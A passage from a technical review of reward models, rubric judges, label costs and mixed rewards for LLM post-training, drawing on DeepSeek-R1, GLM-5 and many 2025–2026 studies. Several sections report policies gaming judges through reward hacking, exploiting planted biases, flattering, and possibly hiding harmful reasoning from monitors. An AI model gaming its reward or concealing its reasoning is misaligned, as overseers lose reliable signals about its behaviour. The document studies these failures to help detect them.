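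The number of criteria would soon become unmanageable, so the system drops any new criterion on which all rollouts score the same and keeps those with the widest spread. This loses little in the short run, because GRPO gets no training signal from a criterion that every rollout meets or, as *CriPO* (2026) stresses, from one that no rollout meets. But this also means that when every rollout shares a fault, the criterion against that fault has no effect.

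DR Tulu averaged 65.6 across four benchmarks, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, at about a thousandth of the cost per query. The same model scored 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The 11.7-point gain reflects all of the reinforcement learning, including separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so it doesn't show how much better evolving rubrics are than fixed ones. All four benchmarks also use rubrics for scoring.

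Policy-aware weighting leaves the criteria alone and changes how much each one counts during training. In POW3R, which Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, introduced, the human weights still define the final evaluation, but the training reward puts more weight on criteria that separate the policy's current rollouts. *RuACT* (2026) gives a simplified version, in which p is the share of rollouts that meet a criterion:

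training weight = human weight × (1 + 2p(1 − p))

A criterion's weight rises by 50% if four of eight rollouts meet it, but by only 22% if one does. GDPO, described earlier, does the opposite and gives rare successes extra weight. It isn't obvious which is better. Favouring evenly split criteria gives a steadier signal, while favouring rare successes pushes the policy towards criteria it rarely meets.

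Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R beat fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 25–40% of the training steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested POW3R independently and found a lead of only about 0.9 points over fixed weights. Faster training is still useful, but changing the weights can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### When responses tie

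Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria produce a limited number of scores, so different responses often tie. Under the warfarin rubric, an answer that only warns about ibuprofen scores 0.5, and so does one that omits the warning but suggests paracetamol and explains when to seek urgent care. GRPO gives both answers the same advantage, although the warning may matter far more to the patient.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study from September 2026, measures tied rewards in two ways. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have the same reward, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups whose rewards are all the same. If six of eight rollouts score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie (53.6%). The policy still learns from this group because its rewards aren't all equal.

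The study compared these measures, and the judges' accuracy, with the quality of the policies that the judges trained, and the three didn't always agree. With the larger of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings from 0 to 10 usually trained better policies than yes-or-no verdicts, but their measured accuracy was lower in all four settings. The finer scores may have made up for some loss of accuracy. But the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because only a rating can be slightly wrong.

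Marking the whole rubric in one call increased ties, especially with a three-billion-parameter judge. For one policy on science prompts, the share of groups with no signal rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Across the study, marking the whole rubric in one call gave better policies in only 6 of 16 comparisons. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation, perhaps because a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

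However, ties don't reliably predict the result. In one medical run, GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without explaining them, and the tie rate was 69.4%, compared with 34.8% when it explained them first. The two policies still finished with almost identical HealthBench scores, 0.262 and 0.261. Many of the study's differences are no larger than the spread between runs, and its main policies had under two billion parameters. Tie rates can help a team find out why a policy isn't learning, but the team still has to test the trained policy.

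### The claims of overall preference

Preference models do better in this research than you would expect from the arguments for rubrics. Zhang and colleagues trained one preference model on 5,000 pairs of the policy's own responses to health prompts, and a second on those pairs plus 5,000 pairs of Gemini responses. They then used each model as the reward for the same policy.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
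|---|---|---|
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Preference model, policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preference model, policy's and Gemini's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs of Gemini responses | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubrics refined with four diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Both preference models beat the unrefined rubrics on win rate and matched them on HealthBench. The refined rubrics beat both preference models, but the version refined only with Gemini responses led by less than a point on win rate. The rubric's quality seems to matter more than the choice between a rubric and a preference model. The preference labels came from GPT-4.1, so these models are also distilled from a judge, and we can learn little from them about human preferences. Zhang and colleagues add that preference models generalise better with more data, and that other teams have trained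 them on up to 20 million samples. That much data is more realistic for general conversation than for medicine.

Preference models should be strongest on stories and casual conversation, but these tasks have the least evidence, so the case for overall preference there rests mainly on argument. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, and Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics with preference models only on health prompts. When Zhang and colleagues selected general prompts by hand, they left out creative writing because a request for a bedtime story can have many good responses. A story can meet a rubric's requirements for a gentle ending and simple words and still be dull, which a child's parent would notice at once. The panel's verdicts with and without a rubric disagreed, which gives this argument some support, although that evidence comes from medicine.

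A team can combine written rubrics with human preferences. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for emotional-support conversations and rewards it when a rubric scores the response people preferred above the one they rejected. People's overall preferences then determine which criteria count, and the team can still read the criteria. This is probably the most promising approach for conversation, though it can only learn priorities that appear in the preference data.

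Settling the dispute would take human raters and a wider range of tasks. Researchers could train the same initial policy on medical advice, conversation and fiction, once with each of three rewards: a preference model built from human choices, a refined rubric, and a judge with no rubric. Each method would have the same budget for labels and scoring. People who had seen neither the rubrics nor the preference data would compare the responses throughout training, including after the rewards had stopped tracking quality. If rubrics kept their lead on fiction, there would be a strong case for using them generally. If they led on medical advice but lost on fiction, the order of the table at the start of this section would be a sound guide to choosing a reward.

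## Which labels a team can produce, and what each kind costs

A team can't build the best reward model for a task without the right labels, so what it can build soon depends on the labelling it already does. A team with a mature evaluation pipeline has judges tested against experts, written criteria, and regression sets, which are fixed sets of prompts rerun after every change to catch anything that got worse. A team with a mature preference-data pipeline has trained annotators, checks on how often they agree, and a steady supply of fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses.

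Suppose each team is building an AI tutor. The evaluation team can have a judge check thousands of rollouts overnight for instructions that would mislead a pupil. The preference team knows which explanations teachers choose, but may never have recorded their reasons.

| Reward | Evaluation pipeline | Preference-data pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, called directly | Ready now | Needs written criteria and a tested judge |
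| Judge-distilled model | Soon, because the judge can label pairs in bulk | Needs a tested judge |
| Outcome model trained on human preferences | Needs annotators and fresh comparisons | Ready now |
| Multi-head model | Soon, if the team keeps the grade for each criterion | Needs annotators to rate each quality |
| Process model | Needs step labels, which the judge could draft | Needs step labels, and annotators trained to give them |

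A team with preference labels is closer to having a rubric than it may seem, because it can test draft criteria on its old comparisons. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 verifier picked the better of two responses 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good rubric and 49.3% with a bad one. Some of that gap comes from how GPT-5 sorted the rubrics, which was partly by how well they separated the two responses, but untested criteria can clearly mislead a judge.

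If the evaluation team trains on its regression sets, it can no longer use them to detect failures, so it needs new prompts for training. It should also keep one judge out of training to grade the results.

### Testing whether a pipeline is mature

A judge's agreement with experts means little unless the team knows how often the experts agree with each other. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people and a judge labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, the people agreed with each other only 60% of the time, while the judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and the other 66%.

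Cohen's kappa corrects these figures for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, agreement of 60% gives a kappa of only 0.2. A team with that result should clarify its standard before it buys more labels or a better judge. Fifty comparisons are also too few for fine distinctions, since the margin of error on 75% agreement is about 12 points.

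Stability is easier to measure than agreement. Banerjee and colleagues asked another judge for 32 verdicts on each pair, and on average 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness matched its majority verdict. But stability is a much weaker test, because a judge can make the same mistake 32 times.

Labels have good coverage when they suit the prompts and responses the policy will handle. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies on a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and the policies ended up worse than the models without that training. The scores came from real people, but they were voting on forum comments, and jokes score well on forums. A team can check its coverage by sampling a few hundred recent user prompts and counting those for which its criteria or annotator guidelines would determine the label.

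The last test is how quickly the team can relabel its data when its standard changes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labelled pairs a week. At that rate, 20,000 pairs take seven to ten weeks, whereas a judge model could relabel them in about a day.

### What human labels cost

Nearly all published prices are for comparisons. Lee and colleagues based their price on a Google service that charged by the word, so longer answers would cost more than the short summaries they priced. *HRLAIF* (2024), a Chinese study, paid three annotators for each pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) combines an earlier estimate of human costs with its own estimate for language models. Banerjee and colleagues divided the crowdworker bill for an old red-teaming project by the number of samples it produced.

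| Source | One human comparison | Label from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | ¥0.32–0.35 to label nine responses |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | Not given |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30–1.55 | $0.01–0.02, including the responses and 32 verdicts |

Cheap labels can be inaccurate. The basic method in *HRLAIF* labelled only 55.55% of maths prompts correctly, and a multi-stage method raised that to 80%.

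Prices for attribute ratings and step labels are hard to find, so a team has to estimate them from how long the labeling takes. Suppose annotators cost $30 an hour. A two-minute comparison then costs $1, which is within the published range. If three people each spend three minutes rating a response on five attributes, the ratings cost $4.50. Discarding half of the annotations, as the HelpSteer2 project did, would double the cost of each one kept.

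If an annotator earns $30 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each step, marking a ten-step maths solution costs $1.67, and the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would cost about $133,000. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour and spends a minute on each of 50 steps costs $167 for a single argument. These times and wages are invented, but they show why a process model for law costs much more than one for school maths.

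Training is cheap by comparison. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU rented at $1.75 an hour.

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how much each kind of data improves a model for the money spent. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Most of the benefit from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. The best human dataset did little until the budget reached $13,000, when it overtook the synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries it never caught up. Splitting $13,000 between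 the two kinds generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

This result depends heavily on the price of a human label. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports prices as low as $0.10. At that price, the 10,000 human pairs in the $13,000 tier would cost $1,000. The result may also be biased towards policies trained on another model's labels, because a language model judged the final policies.

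### How good a rubric judge has to be

A team with good rubrics can skip the reward model and have a judge grade every rollout. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested how good that judge has to be in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They screened 52 language models on medical rubrics and selected 12 as training judges. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3 policies on medical rubrics from HealthBench and on legal and financial ones from PRBench, a similar benchmark written by experts. Three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the trained policies.

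The study measures a judge's agreement with the reference judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of criteria the judge marks as met that the reference also marks as met. Recall is the share of criteria the reference marks as met that the judge also marks as met.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results for seven of the judges on the harder HealthBench prompts.

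| Training judge | F1 | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | Not available |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A judge's agreement with the references doesn't reliably predict how good the policies trained with it will be. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the references much less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but the larger policies trained with each were about equally good. Very weak judges do cause harm, especially to small policies. When the smallest policy was trained with LFM2 24B as the judge, its average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

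The Qwen3 8B judge is the most worrying case, because its F1 matched that of Gemma 4 26B, one of the best training judges, yet the 8B, 4B and 1.7B policies it trained all finished below their starting scores. It was judging its own model only with the 8B policy, so self-judging can't fully explain the declines. During screening, it failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, the highest rate among the 12 judges. That may be related, but Plesner and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

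Without the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge, F1 for 47%, and self-consistency for less than 1%. A team can sensibly use accuracy to rule out clearly unsuitable judges, then do a short training run with each of the two or three cheapest that remain.

The savings are large. A medical run generated about 96,000 rollouts, with 120 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and about 100 steps.

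| Judge | Price per 1,000 rollouts | Price for 96,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | About $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | About $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | About $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | About $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.08 | About $8 |

Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, mostly because its price per token is higher. It used only 3.9 times as many tokens, even though it marked one criterion per call and Gemma marked up to three.

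Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored an average of one point below the best available result. But Plesner and colleagues picked that judge after seeing how its policies performed. A team could decide in advance to use the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy. That rule left an average gap of 2.7 points, and a gap of 6.2 points on the full mix of medical prompts.

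The study's experiments don't fully support its title. Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with Opus or either of the other reference judges, so they can't show that Gemma trains a policy equally well. They also didn't repeat runs with controlled random seeds, and they tested only Qwen3 policies of up to eight billion parameters. They state these limits plainly. All of them work at Handshake AI, which supplies expert-made training data to AI labs and would benefit if training on rubrics were cheap.

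The runs may also have been too short to expose reward hacking, which the study didn't test for. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. This study's runs lasted about 100 steps on medical prompts and 50 on the others. On legal and financial prompts, responses grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and the added length could be useful detail or padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also held the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge meaningfully changed the trained policy. It proposes using several judges and treating their disagreement as part of the training signal.

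### What is left of the cost argument for distillation

Distillation made sense when the alternative was paying a leading model to mark every rollout. Now that marking can cost $43 a run, distillation saves little. Even for the DeepSeek-R1 run, marking all 5.3 million rollouts would cost about $2,400 with Gemma 4 26B, compared with about $706,000 with Opus. Price is still a good reason to distil if only an expensive judge can apply the standard. A team can check this by testing cheap judges on its own rubrics.

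Speed is now the better argument for a discriminative model. Gemma 4 26B takes about 0.51 seconds to mark one medical rollout on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Marking 96,000 rollouts takes about 14 GPU-hours, on top of roughly 24 to train the 8B policy. Marking 5.3 million would take about 750 GPU-hours, compared with under an hour for the discriminative models timed in the earlier comparison, though those scored shorter texts.

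The difference in speed matters most when someone is waiting for an answer or when an agent needs a score after every action. Choosing the best of 16 answers would take Gemma about eight seconds on one GPU, while a discriminative model would take about a hundredth of a second. A distilled model also runs on the team's own machines, as an open-weight judge can, so it avoids the API failures that stopped some of Plesner and colleagues' runs.

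Distillation may also make a small judge dependable. Yu and colleagues built their distilled rubric verifier on Qwen3 8B. When Plesner and colleagues used the same model as a judge without further training, the policies trained against it collapsed. Nobody has compared the two versions directly, so it is only a guess that the extra training prevents the collapse.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

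A team that doesn't want to build a reward model can download one, and it will probably start at the top of a leaderboard. The original RewardBench had become a poor guide by 2024, when *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores correlated with worse policies after training. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder because a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%.

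A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how good it is at selecting responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from maths, coding and other tests, and the models' results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

Training gave different results. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, an early version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before training. The table shows four of the runs. The two result columns use different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

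| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Among reward models that matched the policy and its prompts, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 produced nearly the same result. The highest-scoring reward model was the best at selection but barely improved the policy. It came from a different line of post-training than the policy, although Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pre-trained base. Only five of the 17 runs involved a mismatch, so the size of the resulting penalty is uncertain, but scores on other benchmarks didn't reflect it either. Malik and colleagues advise applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own base model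 instead of using that reward model directly.

Benchmarks can also miss differences between judges that write assessments. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two judges that scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. The policy kept improving with the first judge but collapsed with the second, even as its reward rose. Gemini 3 Pro rated the reasoning as bad in 20.1% of the first judge's correct verdicts and 36.7% of the second's. A judge might prefer a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write bullet points. The comparison covers only one pair of judges, and Gemini also wrote the reference reasons, but a team can run the same check on a few hundred verdicts before training.

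Other benchmarks are no better at predicting how well a reward model works in training. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after PPO.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical reason. A benchmark counts every error equally, but in their simplified model of training, the push on a response depends on how often the policy writes it:

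push on a response = its probability × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose 60% of the tutor's explanations are mediocre and deserve 0.5, 5% are excellent and deserve 1, and the rest deserve 0. The average reward is 0.35, so the push is 0.09 on the mediocre explanations and only 0.03 on the excellent ones. The policy shifts more towards mediocre explanations than excellent ones, even though every reward is correct. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre explanations 0, the average falls to 0.05. The push on the mediocre explanations becomes −0.03 and the push on the excellent ones rises to 0.05, so the error helps the policy improve. An error on a response the policy almost never produces has hardly any effect.

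Shang and colleagues used this idea to weight errors by the harm they do. The weighted scores usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes the correlation was still weak. For now, a team can use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but has to run some training to choose among the good ones.

### Keeping a reward model current

A reward model goes stale gradually as the policy changes, but it can also become outdated immediately if the team switches to a new base model. The PPO results above suggest that a reward model built for one policy may train another badly. A team should therefore keep its labelled data and training recipe in good order, because it will need them to retrain the reward model.

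One remedy is to retrain the reward model during the run. *RLAnything* (2026) updates the reward model alongside the policy, and the reward model became better both at judging individual steps and at predicting their effect on the outcome. That evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the final result, which gives the updates a reliable training signal. Without such a check, the reward model may be trained to repeat its own mistakes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* warns that a policy which rewards itself compounds its errors, and recommends using several reward models or updating them regularly where the risk of reward hacking is high.

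Direct measurements of how quickly a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes are hard to find, so a team has to monitor its own model. Every few hundred steps, it could sample 200 pairs of responses from the current policy, have people label them, and compare the labels with the reward model's scores. At $1.30 a pair, each check costs $260. If agreement is around 75%, the margin of error is six points either way, which is small enough to detect a serious drop in agreement.

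Relabelling costs more, and the two pipelines differ most at this step. A fresh set of 20,000 human comparisons would cost $26,000 at the same price and take the Skywork team at least seven weeks, by which time the policy would have changed again. Model-made pairs would cost between $200 and $400. A preference team that retrains often will probably need a judge to produce most of the labels, with its annotators checking the judge, unless human labels are unusually cheap.

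A team that calls a judge directly has no reward model to retrain, but it still needs these checks, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge that never changes. Teams can automate some of this work. In the experiment with planted biases, an auditing agent that had no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had learned to cheat.

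## Why production systems combine several reward models

A general assistant may have to solve an equation, repair a program, advise someone who takes warfarin and write a bedtime story. The main argument for combining several reward models is that no single kind scores all four tasks well.

The second argument is that different rewards fail in different ways. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Scalar outcome models give steady scores with little compute, but a policy can exploit them more easily. Generative judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one reading to the next. Combining them might therefore offset the weaknesses of each. The opposing view is that one strong judge, given the right instructions, could score nearly everything.

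### Five ways to combine rewards

**Routing** gives each type of task its own reward:

reward = R_k(prompt, response), where k is the prompt's task type

*In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) describes a simple form of routing, in which rules score maths, science and logic, and a generative judge scores creative work by the share of written principles it satisfies. Routing suits GRPO because GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so the two rewards don't need a common scale. Routing fails when a prompt goes to the wrong reward or belongs to two types. For example, the pupil's equation would go to the maths checker, which gives full marks to the solution that says "take 4 from both sides".

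**Adding** gives every response a weighted sum:

reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes how the Qwen2.5-Math models of 2024 combined a right-or-wrong reward with a learned model's score for the whole solution. The learned score distinguishes between answers that get the same right-or-wrong reward. The main danger of combining rewards is that a high score on one part can make up for failure on another. Suppose the tutor earns 1 for a right answer and up to 5 for kindness. A wrong answer with a kindness score of 4 then beats a right answer with a kindness score of 2. Rescaling the kindness score to between 0 and 1 prevents this, because a right answer then earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 1.

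**Gating** makes one reward depend on passing another:

reward = R_main if R_gate ≥ threshold, otherwise a low fixed score

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a response gets 0.1 for the right format and, only if the format is right, another 1 for the right answer, so the possible rewards are 0, 0.1 and 1.1. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, averages a rubric score with a final-answer score and cancels the credit from both if the judge confirms a serious fault. If a gate like these wrongly rejects a good response, nothing else in the response can restore the lost reward. If every rollout fails the gate, the policy learns nothing from the group.

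Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is a well-known early case that combined routing with gating. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The policy received the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that scored above the threshold could still receive a high reward for helpfulness.

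**Staging** changes the reward during training:

reward at step t = R_early up to step T, then R_early + R_late

A team that trains on one reward at a time can train longest on the reward it trusts most and less on one it trusts less. But *GLM-5* warns that optimising for one goal after another can steadily erode skills the policy learned in earlier stages.

**Merging specialists** avoids mixing rewards altogether. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate model for each domain, such as maths, coding or following instructions, with rewards suited to that domain. It then trained a single student to imitate them all on text that the student itself had written:

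loss = sum over specialists of w_i × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the specialist's. Suppose the student has written "Now" and gives "take" a probability of 0.6, "add" 0.3 and "subtract" 0.1, while the maths specialist gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) = 0.78

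and training lowers it by moving probability from "take" to "add". The on-policy distillation described earlier looks only at the token the student happened to write. Here that would give a signal of −1.79, +0.98 or 0, depending on the draw. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary because the cheaper estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable.

The student is not trained on a reward, so nobody has to decide how much kindness is worth relative to a correct answer, although someone still has to choose the weights. But the student also copies the specialists' flaws. If the conversation specialist has learned to flatter, this loss does not discourage the student from flattering too.

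### DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement-learning stage

*DeepSeek-R1* describes in unusual detail a mixed reward that combines routing, adding and staging. Before the stage that used this reward, DeepSeek had put the model through a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and used the result to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. For some reasoning problems that rules couldn't check, DeepSeek-V3 helped select the data by judging the model's answer against a reference.

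The report writes the reward for the second stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

In practice this is mostly routing, because the first two terms apply to different prompts.

| Prompt | Reward | Text it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and logic | Answer match or tests, plus format | Final answer or program, and the tags around the reasoning |
| General, helpfulness set | Learned helpfulness score, plus format | Final summary, and the format |
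| General, safety set | Learned safety score, plus format | Reasoning and summary, and the format |
| All prompts | Share of words in the target language | Reasoning |

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on the 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions mentioned earlier, each of which DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times. DeepSeek had kept a pair only if the average scores differed by more than 1, which removed near-ties but left few examples of fine distinctions. It also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset to make the model less likely to reward length.

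To train its safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The model learned from single responses rather than pairs. This makes sense for safety, because a comparison shows only which of two responses is safer, and both could be dangerous.

DeepSeek scores helpfulness on the final summary alone because the summary is meant for the user and scoring the reasoning could interfere with it. The safety model scores the whole response, because the reasoning can also contain harmful content. Scoring the reasoning for safety could teach a policy to omit a harmful thought while still acting on it, a risk Baker and colleagues found with their coding agent.

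Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so no response gets both scores. On a safety prompt, a blanket refusal may therefore score as high as a careful, useful answer. Llama 2's rule had the same weakness on tagged prompts.

The language term is meant to reduce the language mixing that made R1-Zero hard to read. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. Without the term, the model mixed languages more and more in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent and maths scores held steady, but coding scores fell slightly.

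Even a small difference in the language-consistency reward can determine the advantages when the other rewards tie, because GRPO magnifies it. If four rollouts are all correct and well formatted, but one has 98% of its words in the target language and the others have 100%, that one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer.

The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400. At the first stage's batch size of 512, those 400 steps amount to at most 205,000 rollouts, out of about 870,000 for the whole stage. DeepSeek limited their use because of reward hacking. In a run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes such failures to biases or errors in the reward model.

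The fall in programming skill shows that training did damage, but it is only indirect evidence that the policy exploited flaws in the helpfulness model. Ordinary forgetting could cause the same fall if the policy trained mostly on general questions. For direct evidence, people would have to read the policy's general answers and find that they had got worse while their scores rose. Either way, limiting the number of steps is a sensible precaution, though 400 may be the wrong limit for another policy or reward model.

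It is also hard to tell how much the mixed reward improved R1. The finished model scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 85.5 for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 had also trained on 800,000 new examples and gone through an earlier round of reinforcement learning, and either could account for much of the gain.

### How newer models divide the work

DeepSeek has since abandoned much of this design. In *DeepSeek-V4*, rules and tests still score tasks that are easy to verify, but a generative judge with rubrics replaces the scalar reward models. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and answer at the same time. DeepSeek also replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage with a merge of more than ten specialist models.

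DeepSeek reports that this judge scores robustly and needs few human labels, because the policy can apply its own reasoning when it assesses a response. But the judge may miss the same errors that the policy makes. A policy that can't identify the error in "take 4 from both sides" may write the instruction and then approve it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* instead trains a separate judge to match the median mark that several leading models give each criterion. The judge also earns reward for returning well-formed output. This should make the judge less dependent on any one model's mistakes, although errors that all the leading models share would remain.

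Z.ai kept all three kinds of reward for GLM-5 and used them in stages. The first stage mixed maths, science, code and problems that need tools, and gave each a right-or-wrong reward from a judge or test system chosen for that source. The second trained agents on software, terminal and search tasks with verifiable results. The third covered general requests and blended rules, scalar outcome models and generative judges. In this stage, Z.ai treated correctness as a prerequisite, then aimed for empathy and for quality in tasks such as translation and role-play. It also added responses written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tends to make the style verbose and formulaic.

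At the end of training, Z.ai distils the final checkpoints of earlier stages back into the model to recover abilities it has lost. The method computes each token's advantage from the gap between the teacher checkpoint and the student model, so it needs only one rollout per prompt, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage.

Three reports from 2025 describe using different rewards for different kinds of task. For Qwen3, Alibaba used rules to score tasks with clear requirements, a language model to compare other answers with a reference, and, when there was no reference, a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with checkers where it could, and had the model compare its own open-ended responses against rubrics. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, trained its open model Olmo 3 with answer matching, tests and constraint checks, and used a language-model judge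 for general conversation.

| Model | Tasks with checkable results | Open-ended requests | Way of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules and tests | Learned helpfulness and safety models | Routing, adding and staging |
| Qwen3 | Rules, or a judge with a reference answer | Reward model trained on human preferences | Routing and staging |
| Kimi K2 | Checkers and tests | The model judging itself with rubrics | Routing |
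| Olmo 3 | Answer matching, tests and constraint checks | Language-model judge | Routing |
| GLM-5 | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judges or test systems | Rules, scalar models and generative judges | Staging, blending and distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The model judging itself with rubrics | Specialists merged by distillation |

All six use checkable results wherever they can. They disagree about how to handle open-ended requests, and especially about scalar reward models. Z.ai values their low variance, while DeepSeek no longer uses them. Both companies give reasons, but neither compares the two designs in a controlled test, so these reports are better evidence of what capable teams chose than of what works best.

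Closed laboratories reveal much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long evaluations of their models but say little about the rewards that trained them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* covers individual methods they have published, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards and Deliberative Alignment. The papers on these methods don't show which rewards trained a current product, or in what proportions. OpenAI's statement that its graders don't see the chain of thought is one of the few specific disclosures.

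### Testing a mixture against its parts

Controlled experiments change only the reward and keep everything else fixed. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, ran one with three scores, each between 0 and 1. For the first, GPT-5 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a Qwen judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). For the second, the same judge rates the whole response without the rubric. For the third, programs check explicit constraints such as a word limit. When a prompt has such constraints, the reward is

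reward = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

and when it has none, the code score drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

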